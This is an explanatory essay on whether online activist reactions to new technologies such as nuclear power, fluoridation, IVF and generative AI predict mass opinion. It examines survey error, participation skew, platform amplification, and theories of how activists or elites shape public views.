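# When online activist reactions to a new technology predict mass opinion

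## Online reactions, mass opinion and what it means for one to predict the other

In 1976, when activists were already campaigning against nuclear power, Americans favored building more nuclear plants by 61% to 22%. Ten years later, they opposed it by 78% to 19%. Both figures come from the poll series in ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011). Fluoridated drinking water has also had opponents for decades, but an April 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 43% of American adults still favored it and 26% opposed it.

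With nearly every new technology, forecasters, companies and governments have to judge whether the objections of people who feel strongly about it predict how the rest of the population will come to see it. Both histories bear on this question. Most of these objections now appear online, where an analyst can count them within hours. Surveys are slower and cost more, and for a technology that is a few months old there may be none. Whether online posts can serve as an early survey depends on what "predict" means, and people use the word in several senses.

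### Posts and surveys

An online activist reaction consists of the public posts, petitions, boycotts and campaigns of people who have chosen to speak for or against a technology. Mass opinion is the distribution of views in the whole adult population, including people who never post.

Because the posters chose to speak, a count of their posts mixes which side people are on with how much they care. Political scientists call how much an issue matters to a person its salience. Someone can dislike AI-generated pictures, tell a pollster so, and not think about them again for a year. People who care deeply about an issue are more likely to contact their representatives or join protests, according to the political science site Good Authority (2024), and they are presumably more likely to post about it too.

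A rise in the share of hostile posts could therefore mean that more people have turned against the technology. It could also mean that nobody has changed sides, but critics have come to feel more strongly or supporters have gone quiet. Bovet, Morone and Makse (2016), in *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, found a case of supporters going quiet. They sorted Twitter users into Trump and Clinton supporters during the 2016 US presidential campaign. On October 28, the director of the FBI told Congress about newly found emails that might bear on the closed Clinton investigation. Trump's share of Twitter support then jumped, mostly because Clinton's supporters posted less.

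A representative survey avoids this by inviting people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, which in the United States is often the Postal Service's list of home addresses. Some people refuse, and the refusals are not random, so the pollster weights the answers. If college graduates make up too much of the sample, each answer from a person without a degree counts for more.

An opt-in poll surveys people who signed up to answer, often through an advertisement or a website that offers rewards. Pollsters also weight these answers, but weighting only partly corrects the error that self-selection causes. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three random samples with three opt-in samples, nearly 30,000 people in all, who were asked the same questions in 2021. It checks their answers against 28 facts known from government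 data. The random samples missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the opt-in samples missed by about 11 points, which is a problem for anyone using them to measure what young people think of a new technology.

Some opt-in respondents answer "yes" to everything to collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that 10% of an opt-in sample of 11,114 people claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Mercer tried three ways of screening such people out, and two helped somewhat. The third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a file of registered voters. This raised the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7% to 12%, because it mostly removed honest people who would not give their address. The distortion is worst for rare behavior such as activism. If 2% of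 adults have boycotted a product over its use of AI, and 8% of an opt-in sample says yes to everything, the poll will report that about 10% have.

Representative surveys are also skewed toward politically engaged people, though much less than online posts are. The random samples in the 2021 comparison overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because politically engaged people are more willing to join survey panels.

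Then there is sampling error, the amount by which a random sample misses purely by the luck of the draw. Annenberg's 43% for fluoridation came from 1,639 adults, with a margin of sampling error of 3.5 points, so the true share probably lay between 39.5% and 46.5%. "Probably" has a conventional meaning here: if one ran the survey a hundred times, about 95 of the ranges obtained in this way would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ give a certain answer, the margin is

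$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$ comes to about 3 points. (The same formula gives only 2.4 points for Annenberg's sample. Weighting and other features of a survey's design usually widen the margin.)

Change is harder to measure than a single share because both surveys carry an error. The margin on the difference between two surveys like Annenberg's is about 1.4 times the margin on one, or 5 points, so a 4-point rise may not reflect a real change. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) estimates that the real margin is often about double the published one, once it accounts for people who refuse, people the list leaves out and people who misunderstand the question. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, restricts the margin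 of sampling error to random samples, so it does not apply to opt-in polls or online posts. Collecting more posts, even millions more, does not correct the bias from who chooses to write them.

### Level, direction and lead

Someone who says that online reactions predict public opinion may be making any of three claims.

The strictest claim, about level, is that the share of critics online equals their share in the public. If 80% of the posts on a technology are hostile, then 80% of adults are hostile to it too. A looser claim, about direction, is only that the majority online and the majority in the public are on the same side. The claim about lead is that online opinion moves before public opinion does, whatever the two percentages are. Economists and forecasters call a measure that does this regularly a leading indicator.

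A signal can fail badly on level and still succeed on lead. In the following table, all the numbers are invented.

| Quarter | Critics among people posting (%) | Critics among all adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 75 | 20 |
| 4 | 85 | 35 |
| 5 | 85 | 45 |
| 6 | 85 | 45 |

The posts overstate the level of criticism among adults by 40 to 55 points in every quarter. They also get the direction wrong, since critics are always a majority online and never one among adults. But the 15-point rise online in quarter 3 is followed by an equal rise among adults in quarter 4, and the 10-point rise online in quarter 4 by an equal rise in quarter 5. An analyst who read the posts as a survey in quarter 3 would have concluded that three quarters of the public was hostile, when the figure was one in five. Adding that quarter's online rise to the actual figure would have correctly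 predicted 35% for the next quarter.

Posts could also match the surveys exactly but move at the same time as them. Such posts could serve as a cheap survey, but they would not forecast opinion. Direction is the easiest of the three to get right by luck. If most posts about every new technology are hostile, they will match the direction of public opinion whenever the public turns against one.

Online posts can give the wrong percentages for mass opinion and still carry information about it. *Comparing covariation among vaccine hesitancy and broader beliefs* examined tweets alongside a nationally representative US survey. The shares of people holding each belief were very different in the two, but the pattern of which beliefs go together was much the same. This doesn't show that posts shift before mass opinion does. *Social media analyses for social measurement* (2016) suggests that posts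 might predict opinion without covering the population because they may condense wider conversations that surveys also pick up. Whether this holds for arguments about a technology needs checking case by case.

In the 2016 election study, Bovet and colleagues extracted a trend in support from 171 million tweets that ran 10 days ahead of the New York Times average of national polls. By their own account, however, it mainly measured how engaged Clinton's supporters were. Leading the polls is also different from leading public opinion. *Correcting public opinion trends through Bayesian data assimilation* (2021), discussing the same lag, points out that a poll takes days to carry out. An average of polls is presumably even more out of date, so tweets could move at the same time as opinion and still run a week ahead of the polls. The paper also suggests that people react on Twitter some days before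 they decide how to vote, which would be a true lead. But it warns that smoothed series can correlate spuriously, because shifting one smooth curve along another to find the best fit will often produce a decent fit even if the two are unrelated.

Besides, ten days is a short time. A company deciding whether to build a product around a disputed technology wants to know about the next few years.

### What a fair test of lead needs

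A fair test needs a dated online reaction, repeated surveys with unchanged wording, and cases in which an outcry came to nothing.

Somebody can find an angry post that came before almost any turn in public opinion, so the tester has to establish when the reaction began and how big it was before looking at what the public did next. The tester also has to record whether the reaction was for or against the technology, because a count of posts measures only attention, which rises with approval as well as anger. *Public Response to Obamacare on Twitter* found large jumps in the number of tweets about US health care reform around key events, while public opinion on the reform hardly changed. Treating each jump as a warning would have produced repeated false alarms.

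The surveys need to include at least one reading before the reaction and several after it, some of them months later, because shifts in opinion after dramatic news are sometimes short-lived. The nuclear series has no readings between July 1976 and April 1979, and the accident at the Three Mile Island plant had happened by then, so nobody can tell from that series alone how far opinion had moved before the accident.

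The wording of the question also has to stay the same. As Smith (2005) put it in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*, "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." If the question and the answers both change, there is no way to separate the effect of the new wording from a real shift in opinion. The same pollsters also had a second nuclear question, which mentioned the country's energy needs. In June 2001 they asked both versions and found 42% support with the plain one and 46% with the other. The plain version found 44% support in 2008, and the other found 52% in 2009. Comparing those two results would suggest that nuclear power won over a majority in a year, but some of the rise may come from the wording.

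For testing whether online reactions precede changes in mass opinion, a clumsy question asked the same way for ten years is more useful than a series of better ones. Schuman and Scott (1989) looked at two experiments from 1974, repeated in 1982, in which different respondents got different forms of the same question, for instance with and without a "don't know" option. The form changed the answers, but comparing each form with itself eight years later led to similar conclusions about how opinion had changed.

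The failed outcries are what people most often leave out. Suppose a researcher collects ten technologies that the public turned against and finds that a loud reaction came before all ten. It looks like a perfect record. Now add forty technologies that drew the same kind of reaction and that people accepted anyway, and the reaction was right one time in five. (These numbers are invented too. A full count would also include technologies that the public rejected without any outcry beforehand.)

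Such cases are easy to find. Vocal critics demanded a ban on research into in-vitro fertilisation when it came to Australia, but public support for its use by infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites the panic about privacy that followed early portable cameras and faded as people got used to them. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* describes past fears that novels, and later radio, were ruining the young. Because these outcries all happened offline, they can show whether critics' reactions in general predict public opinion, but not whether online reactions do.

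The tester also has to choose the survey question and the year in advance, because a free choice of both can make either nuclear power or in-vitro fertilisation count as a success or a failure for the activists. By 1986 the public had joined the critics of nuclear power, but by 2025, 61% of Americans favored using it, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found that 82% of Americans consider in-vitro fertilisation morally acceptable, which looks like a defeat for its critics, but the same people split 49% to 43% on destroying the frozen embryos that the procedure creates.

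### Views of what the reactions tell a forecaster

One view is that online outrage is a poor guide to mass opinion because it comes from a small, unrepresentative group whose posts the platforms amplify. *Dream machine* (2026) takes this view of the backlash against generative AI. A second view is that activists' reactions are a leading indicator, because the public later adopts their position. A third is that majority opinion is the wrong thing for a forecaster to track, because a small group that cares intensely can decide what happens to a technology while most people are still indifferent to it.

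## The view that online outrage comes from an unrepresentative few

Even if every angry post about a technology is sincere, a forecaster may learn little from them about mass opinion, because they can come from a small number of people with very strong views. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, the psychologists Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue that the norms people meet on social media are often more extreme than the ones they meet offline, so readers come away with a false idea of what other people think. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance.

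### How a minority fills a feed

Most social media platforms miss a large part of the population. In 2025, 84% of US adults used YouTube and 71% used Facebook, according to Pew Research Center (2025). PRSA's *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026) gives the same survey's figures for TikTok (37%), Reddit (26%) and X (21%). An analyst who reads only X can therefore see posts from at most about a fifth of US adults.

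Many of those users only read. Tubefilter's *About half of the adult TikTok users in the U.S. have posted* (2024) reports that 52% of these users had ever posted a video, which includes people who posted only once. In Britain, *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, puts the share of adult social media users who post, share or comment at 49%, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its method in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Even among people who post, a few do most of the writing. In South Korea, *Census of Twitter users* found that 10% of users wrote 80% of the content, and more than half contributed almost nothing.

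The people who post about politics also tend to feel strongly about it. Hughes (2019), in *A small group of prolific users account for a majority of political tweets*, looked at a year of tweets by American adults and found that 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. Of these prolific users, 55% called themselves very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of the users who tweeted but didn't tweet about politics.

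Political posting has probably become more skewed toward people with strong partisan feelings since 2020. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024*, used the American National Election Studies, a large representative survey, and found that people of all political views posted less about politics on Facebook and X in 2024 than in 2020. But those who liked one party far better than the other still posted the most, and posting rose more sharply with the strength of that preference than it had in 2020, especially on X.

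Then the platform decides which posts to show. If it ranks them by the likes, replies and shares they will probably attract, readers see more of whatever provokes people. A review, *Morality in the anthropocene*, reports that tweets with moral and emotional language are more likely to be shared than neutral ones, whether politicians or ordinary people write them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) examined Twitter's ranking directly and concluded that it amplified divisive posts. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, so the size of the effect may differ for other people.

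Readers who see a lot of anger online can conclude that a lot of people are angry. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,090 Americans in three studies what share of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. The average guess was 43%, but the true figure was 3%. People also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when only 8.5% had.

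People estimated how much toxic accounts post much more accurately than they estimated the number of such accounts. In the first study, they thought that toxic accounts wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, toxic or not, and the real figure was 33%. But their guess for the number of toxic accounts was about thirteen times too high. People in the second study understood the word "toxic", since they sorted sample comments into toxic and harmless quite accurately, but they still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic comments.

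It is less clear that social media feeds cause the mistake. People who spent more time on Reddit, or on social media in general, did not guess noticeably better or worse, which would be surprising if exposure misled them. People also overestimate small groups of many kinds, as Lee and colleagues point out, so some of the error may have nothing to do with social media. The 3% figure depends on a strict definition, because a comment counted only if the classifier estimated that nine readers in ten would find it severely toxic. With a threshold of five in ten, 33% of accounts qualify, and the gap between guess and reality shrinks from 38 points to 8. The participants were also opt-in respondents, although the researchers matched them to the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity.

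### What the headline figures count

Robertson and colleagues cite four figures to show that a small minority produces much of the activity online: 10% of users write 97% of political tweets, 3% of accounts write 33% of all content, 1% of communities start 74% of conflicts, and 0.1% of users share 80% of fake news. All four figures come from other researchers' studies, and the original findings are narrower than these summaries.

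The 97% is from Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019), the analysis behind Hughes's figures. Pew linked the survey answers of 2,427 adults to their 1.1 million public tweets from June 2018 to June 2019. It classed a tweet as political only if it mentioned something like a national politician, a party or voting, so a post attacking an AI image generator would not have counted.

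For *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) ran 18 months of comments through a Google classifier. Accounts that had posted at least one severely toxic comment made up 3.1% of accounts and wrote 33.3% of all comments. Only 0.8% of all comments were toxic, and nearly everything else these accounts wrote was ordinary conversation. Part of the pattern follows from the definition, since someone who comments a thousand times has many more chances to post a severely toxic comment than someone who comments twice. Most of the toxic comments (71%) came from accounts that posted only a handful each, not from a hard core.

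*Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018) studied cases in which members of one Reddit community went to another to attack it. It found that fewer than 1% of 36,000 communities started 74% of these conflicts. The 1% refers to communities, not people, and a community can have a great many members. Very active members tended to start the conflicts and much less active ones carried them out, so the participants seem to have been a broader group than the 1% suggests.

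The fake news figure rests on the fewest accounts. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 0.1% of the people studied accounted for nearly 80% of the fake news shared. The sample had 16,442 people, as Sloat noted in Inverse, so 0.1% is about 16 accounts. That would be weak evidence alone, but a much larger study of the 2020 election found nearly the same concentration. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) found that 2,107 of 664,391 voters, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. They seemed to do this by persistently retweeting by hand, not by using bots.

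I think it is still true that a small share of users writes most of the posts, but that doesn't mean their opinions are unusual. If one adult in ten wrote every post about a technology, and that tenth had the same mix of views as everyone else, the opinions in the posts would match those in a survey. The posts would misrepresent public opinion only if people on one side posted more than people on the other.

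### Participation skew

Participation skew is the distortion that results when they do. Suppose that critics are a share $p$ of the public and that each of them posts, on average, $k$ times as often as everyone else. Then the critics' share of posts is

$$s=\frac{pk}{pk+1-p}.$$

If 15 people in a group of 100 are critics who each post nine times a month, and the other 85 each post once, the critics make up 15% of the group but write 61% of the posts (135 of 220).

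An analyst has the opposite problem, because the feed is visible and the public is not. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{s}{s+k(1-s)}.$$

Here is what a feed with 60% critical posts implies about the public for several values of $k$.

| How many times as often critics post ($k$) | Critics among the public (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 43 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 9 | 14 |

The same feed could come from a public in which a solid majority are critics or one in which only one person in seven is. An analyst cannot work out $k$ from the posts alone, because that requires knowing the share of critics in the population, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

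Ranking makes the overrepresentation of critics worse. If critics post $k$ times as often as other users, and the platform shows each critical post $r$ times as often as any other post, a critic's posts appear in feeds $kr$ times as often as another user's. Critics who post three times as often and get three times the exposure per post take up as much of a feed as critics who post nine times as often with no extra exposure.

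How large is $k$ in practice? The Pew Research Center data allow a rough answer for one political question. People who strongly disapproved of President Trump were 48% of the public, 55% of adults on Twitter and the authors of 72% of political tweets. Putting 48% and 72% into the formula gives a $k$ of about 2.8. Some of this comes from who joined Twitter, and more of it from who posted once there. (Pew counted tweets by author, not by what they said about Trump, so this measures who was talking and not what the feed looked like.)

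The data behind the 2.8 figure also contain a gap of about nine. People who felt strongly about Trump, whether for or against him, were 77% of the public but wrote 97% of the political tweets, nearly ten times as many per person as everyone else. Because both camps felt strongly, much of the skew cancelled out. A new technology might have passionate critics but supporters who merely find it handy, in which case $k$ could be much closer to ten than to three.

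Stereotypes about who is online can be misleading about the direction of the skew. In Pew's sample, adults under 30 wrote 20% of all tweets but only 4% of the political ones, while people aged 65 and over wrote 10% of all tweets and 33% of the political ones.

The skew can also change quickly. Törnberg estimates, from people's own reports of how often they posted, that in 2020 Democratic voters' share of political posting on Twitter was about 45 points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead, a swing of about 50 points. The national popular vote moved by about 6 points over the same period, so anyone who treated the platform as a poll would have wrongly inferred a landslide. Democrats still slightly outnumbered Republicans among X's users in 2024, and they still visited, but they posted far less.

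### The argument applied to AI

In *Dream machine*, Pete Woodbridge and John O'Hare apply this reasoning to generative AI. Under the heading "The Perception Gap", they argue that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports" the view that the backlash is an amplified loud minority rather than a broad consensus. They say a vocal group of artists, writers and very active internet users organizes boycotts, signs open letters and floods comment sections, while most people quietly use AI for mundane things.

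They start from research on Twitter's vocal minority and silent majority, which they say carries over directly to AI. This shows that the backlash *could* come from a loud minority, just as the table above allows for a public with 14% critics. They need surveys to find out whether it does, and they cite two. In Stanford's AI Index Report 2025, 55% of people across 26 countries think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 52% in 2022. In a 2024 YouGov poll across 17 markets, nearly a third of consumers felt more positive about generative AI tools than a year earlier, and 22% felt more negative.

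These results are evidence against the idea that everyone hates AI, but weaker evidence that the critics are few. If 55% see more benefits than drawbacks, the other 45% did not say so, though some were presumably undecided. The YouGov question measures change, so it doesn't show how many people were hostile to begin with. Both results also combine many countries, so opinion in the United States can turn against AI while the average becomes more favorable.

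The dates of the polls are a bigger problem. The book came out on May 21, 2026, but one of its polls is from 2024 and another is from a report published in 2025. Three days before the book came out, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) had described a growing backlash in the United States. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman rejects the suggestion that the critics are a vocal but unrepresentative minority, citing a Pew survey of American adults. Polls from 2024 can't show which side is right about 2026.

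Woodbridge and O'Hare put more weight on what people buy. In 2024, people online called for a boycott of the horror film *Late Night with the Devil* because it contained three AI-generated images, but it still had a record opening for its distributor. The studio A24 was ridiculed for its AI-generated posters for *Civil War*, and that film also did well. Studios have reason to care about these results, which suggest that the outrage did not cost much. But ticket sales are a poor measure of opinion, because someone can dislike AI images in films and still buy a ticket to a film they want to see. Nobody knows how either film would have sold without the controversy.

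Use is an equally unreliable measure of approval, as some of the book's own numbers show. In the annual surveys of the Game Developers Conference, the share of developers who used generative AI rose from 31% in 2024 to 36% in 2026, while the share with a negative view of it rose from 18% to 52%.

The book is also inconsistent about people who choose to speak up. It prominently cites a British government consultation on AI and copyright, in which 88% of those who answered through the online portal wanted AI companies to license the work they use. About 10,000 people chose to respond that way. If skewed participation is a reason to doubt comment sections, it is also a reason to doubt that the 88% reflects what creators in general want.

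### A skewed feed can still move first

Even if a technology's critics are a small minority, their posts may still predict mass opinion, and under some conditions a feed that overrepresents them would detect a change in opinion earlier than a representative sample. Suppose critics post nine times as often as everyone else and their share of the public rises from 2% to 3%. Two surveys of 1,000 people each, one before the rise and one after, could easily miss it, because a one-point difference is within their sampling error. In the feed, the critics' share of posts would rise from 16% to 22%.

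This works only if $k$ stays at nine. The same jump would appear with no new critics if the original 2% became angrier and posted about one and a half times as much. Given the swing on X between 2020 and 2024, it would be rash to assume that $k$ stays constant. Finding out whether online criticism usually rises because there are new critics or because existing critics post more requires comparing how posts and surveys change over time. Knowing how few people write the posts is not enough.

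A conversation that starts with a few accounts can also spread beyond them. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) describes a study that traced conversations on X about mass deportations from the United Kingdom to a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024. The study found that mentions then spread outward over time. An analyst who dismissed those accounts that November as an unrepresentative few would have been right about them but would not have anticipated the spread.

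## The view that activists move first and the public follows

A group can be unrepresentative of the public today and still hold the view that most people will hold in five years. So someone who expects the public to follow the activists can accept that a few intense people write most of the posts. The disagreement is about what everyone else will think once they have to form a view.

There are three fairly different reasons to expect the public to side with activist critics of a technology. The critics may have encountered a harm before other people did. They may supply arguments and images that others later use. Or their protests may attract news coverage that turns people against the technology, more or less regardless of its content. These reasons lead to different forecasts, though people often treat them as one.

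### Critics who meet the harm first

A new technology rarely hurts everybody at once. If translation software takes work from freelance translators, the translators will notice long before a pollster asks the public about it. If the software later takes work from call-center staff and paralegals, the translators' complaints will look like a prediction in hindsight, although the translators were only describing what had already happened to them.

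*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares the spread of a risk's effects to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. The ripples first reach the victims, or whoever hears of the problem first, then the company or agency responsible, and sometimes a whole industry. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were delighted until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%.

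A stronger version of the idea is that resistance is a sign that something is going wrong with the technology, not a defect in the public, and that it helps organizations learn. Bauer and Gaskell's *Researching the public sphere of biotechnology* takes this from a 1993 conference at London's Science Museum that compared nuclear power, information technology and genetic engineering, where it was the main thesis. On this view, a company that treats a protest purely as a public relations problem is ignoring useful information about faults in its technology.

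Activists may notice a technology's faults before the public does, but the public won't necessarily turn against it. The company may fix the fault in response to the protest, in which case most people never have a reason to object. A forecaster who took the protest as a sign of coming mass opposition would then be wrong, even though the activists were right about the technology.

Public concern also doesn't track harm very closely. In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues listed indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as well-documented dangers that drew relatively little public interest. But a small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a genetics laboratory, can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. A train wreck that kills many people may cause less alarm, because people think they understand trains.

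Forecasting mass opinion from early harm therefore requires estimating how far the harm will spread. If 2% of workers lose their jobs to a tool and the losses stop there, those workers' complaints are accurate, but the other 98% have no similar experience to complain about.

### Critics who supply the arguments

People asked about an unfamiliar technology rely on reasons they have picked up from others. Kasperson and colleagues describe activist groups, along with scientists, the news media and circles of friends, as "amplification stations" that receive information about a risk, strengthen or weaken parts of it, and pass it on. Adding or removing a symbol may be the most powerful way to do this. For example, a waste disposal site becomes a "dump", and nuclear power calls up mushroom clouds. The documentary *Gasland* gave opponents of fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, a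 similar symbol to rally around. It increased online searches, social media posts and press coverage about fracking, and local screenings helped to mobilize protesters.

Activists can sway the public whether or not the harm they warn of is real. *Balanced Journalism Amplifies Minority Positions* (Kiss, Perrella and Rath, 2018) examines a 2010 vote on fluoridation in Waterloo, Ontario. The city had fluoridated its water for 44 years, scientists overwhelmingly considered the practice safe, and most of the city council supported it. A small group called WaterlooWatch and one councillor led the campaign to end fluoridation, which won by 50.3% to 49.7%.

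The researchers coded nearly a hundred articles and letters in the local daily newspaper. Half of the letters opposed fluoridation, and the critical letters started appearing far earlier than the supportive ones. The newspaper quoted activists 31 times, only once in favor of fluoridation. It quoted scientists more often, and half of their quotations were supportive, but these appeared mainly in the last weeks of the campaign. A reporter told the researchers that he had covered the story as a tug-of-war between two sides, although he knew that most of the evidence supported one side.

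Kiss and colleagues analyzed the newspaper, so they can show how a few organized people publicized their arguments in a city, but not how many readers were persuaded. Voters also had other cues. The mayor didn't say how she would vote until about two weeks before the election, and her three mayoral rivals all opposed fluoridation.

If activists supply the public's arguments, people outside the movement should start giving the activists' reasons, perhaps in the same words. A pollster could check for this with an open question about why people hold their views. These reasons might appear in the answers before the overall share of opponents changes, which would make them more useful to a forecaster than another count of angry posts.

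### Coverage as a cause of opposition

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that more news coverage of a disputed technology could be enough by itself to increase public opposition to it. Mazur wrote that "media attention tends to elicit a conservative public bias", where "conservative" means cautious about the new technology, not right-wing.

Even balanced coverage can make people more worried about a technology. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that a large volume of information revives fears people already had and makes past accidents easier to recall, and that reassuring statements may not cancel this out. They cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. If Weinberg is right, someone who reads five articles calling a technology dangerous and five calling it safe could end up more worried than someone who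 has read nothing. Protest could then sustain itself, because protests make news, the news creates opponents, and some of them join the next protest. A forecaster who believed this would give much more weight to the number of articles than to their content.

The early evidence for the hypothesis was indirect. *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* (Gutteling, 2005) explains that Mazur compared the amount of news coverage with measures such as the size of demonstrations in a given year or the number of threatening letters. These measure activism rather than mass opinion. They would also rise and fall with coverage even if the news changed nobody's mind, since journalists report on large demonstrations.

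Mazur also looked at national opinion on fluoridation in the United States between 1945 and 1980. According to Kiss and colleagues, opposition stayed low and stable even as coverage declined. Mazur inferred, but did not demonstrate, that heavy coverage would not have increased support. The pattern does not fit the hypothesis well, because if coverage creates opposition, less coverage should reduce it. Perhaps the remaining opponents were committed enough to stay opposed without news coverage.

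Many authors cited Mazur's hypothesis over the next two decades, but Gutteling found that nobody had published new data on it. Gutteling then tested it on biotechnology, studying media content and public reactions together. The data came from an international project, probably the one Bauer and Gaskell describe. In that project, teams in 14 countries analyzed how leading newspapers had covered biotechnology from 1973 to 1996 and surveyed the public in late 1996. The results did not support the hypothesis.

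How much this counts against Mazur's hypothesis depends on the surveys. A single round in 1996 could show whether countries with more coverage had more opponents, but those countries differ in many other ways. It could not show whether opposition rose within a country after coverage did, which is what the hypothesis is about. Mazur did not drop the idea and gave the "quantity of coverage theory" its own chapter in a later book, *Technical Controversies over Public Policy*. Still, a surge in coverage alone gives a forecaster little reason to expect opposition to grow.

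### Do people follow activists or politicians?

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller proposed an influential theory in which activists play a much smaller role. He argued that most people pay little attention to politics and get what they know about an issue from elites, mainly politicians, officials, journalists and experts. People who follow politics closely receive more messages from elites, but they tend to accept only those from their own side. People answer poll questions with whatever considerations are on their minds at the time.

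If this view is right, the most attentive people will move furthest toward the elite position when elites agree on an issue. When elites split along party lines, attentive supporters of different parties will move apart. Most people will have no settled view of a new technology that no prominent politician has mentioned, so a forecaster should watch for party leaders taking sides.

Taeku Lee argues in *Mobilizing Public Opinion* (2002) that during the US civil rights movement, grassroots organizations and local protests first brought the demand for racial equality to the general public's attention, and that it then reached the agendas of political elites. Lee supports this with surveys, media coverage, historical accounts and presidential archives.

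This is probably the best-known case for activists leading opinion, and it concerns a far bigger change than any dispute over a gadget. But one of Lee's sources is the mail that constituents sent to politicians, which Lee treats as a form of public opinion. Letters, like online posts, come from people who chose to speak, so a surge in them shows what Lee calls "activated mass opinion". The evidence about everyone else has to come from the surveys.

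The movement's influence is also hard to separate from that of politicians, because in the 1960s activists mobilized on a huge scale at the same time as political leaders pushed for landmark civil rights laws. The two theories overlap too, since Zaller counted some activists among the elites. If activists persuade politicians, who then persuade the public, Zaller is right about whom the public follows, but activist reactions still predict later public opinion.

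It is easier to test whether politicians do follow committed citizens. For *Who Leads?* (2019), Barberá, Casas and colleagues collected every tweet that members of the US Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, about 650,000 excluding retweets. They compared these with tweets from 10,000 supporters of each party, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and a random sample of about 25,000 American users. They used software to sort the tweets into topics and kept 46 that covered political issues, such as gun violence, the Keystone XL pipeline and surveillance by the National Security Agency.

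They then used each group's attention to an issue over seven days to predict every group's attention to it on the next day. The model also included the tweets of 36 large media outlets, to partly account for the possibility that politicians and citizens were both merely reacting to the news.

Congress followed the public more than it led it. If Republican supporters gave an issue 10 percentage points more of their attention for one day, the model predicts that each party in Congress would give it about 3 extra points in total over the next 15 days. Republican supporters would respond with only 1.25 points to the same jump by Republicans in Congress, and with 0.75 points to one by Democrats in Congress.

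Among citizens, members of Congress responded mainly to party supporters and less to people who followed the news. There was little evidence that they responded to the general public. Changes in what Congress talked about were a very poor predictor of what the random sample of users talked about.

Committed people can therefore move first, at least relative to politicians. But the finding is about which issues people discuss, not which side they take. Barberá and colleagues also point out that their method cannot rule out an unmeasured event that influenced both groups. The predictions cover only two weeks.

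### Why a true mechanism may not allow a forecast

Even if people join a protest when they see enough others joining, that does not mean anyone can predict how far the protest will spread. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic example in 1978, of a crowd that might or might not riot. His example applies equally well to public opposition to a technology.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak out before that person does too. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 speaks out first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken out.

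If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still speaks out, but one speaker is no longer enough to persuade anyone else, and the protest ends with one participant.

In general, if $N(x)$ is the number of people whose threshold is at most $x$, and $x_t$ people have spoken out by step $t$, then

$$x_{t+1}=N(x_t).$$

The protest stops growing when $N(x)=x$. In the original crowd, $N(x)=x+1$ until everyone has joined, so one more person is always willing to join. Raising one person's threshold can stop the growth at almost any point.

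| Change to the original crowd | People who speak out | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 49.50 |
| One threshold rises from 50 to 51 | 50 | 49.51 |
| One threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 1 | 49.51 |

The mechanism is the same in every row, and the crowds are almost identical. No one could distinguish the second crowd from the third by their average thresholds, even if a survey measured them perfectly. Yet afterwards, the first crowd would look like a public that had been ready to revolt, and the third like one that had ignored an eccentric.

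The example was built to be fragile, with exactly one person at each threshold. If two people instead had each threshold from 0 to 49, the number who have spoken out would grow from 2 to 6, 14, 30, 62 and finally 100, and no single person could stop it by having a higher threshold. Some cascades are therefore quite predictable, but only to someone who knows how many people have low thresholds, and people may not know their own.

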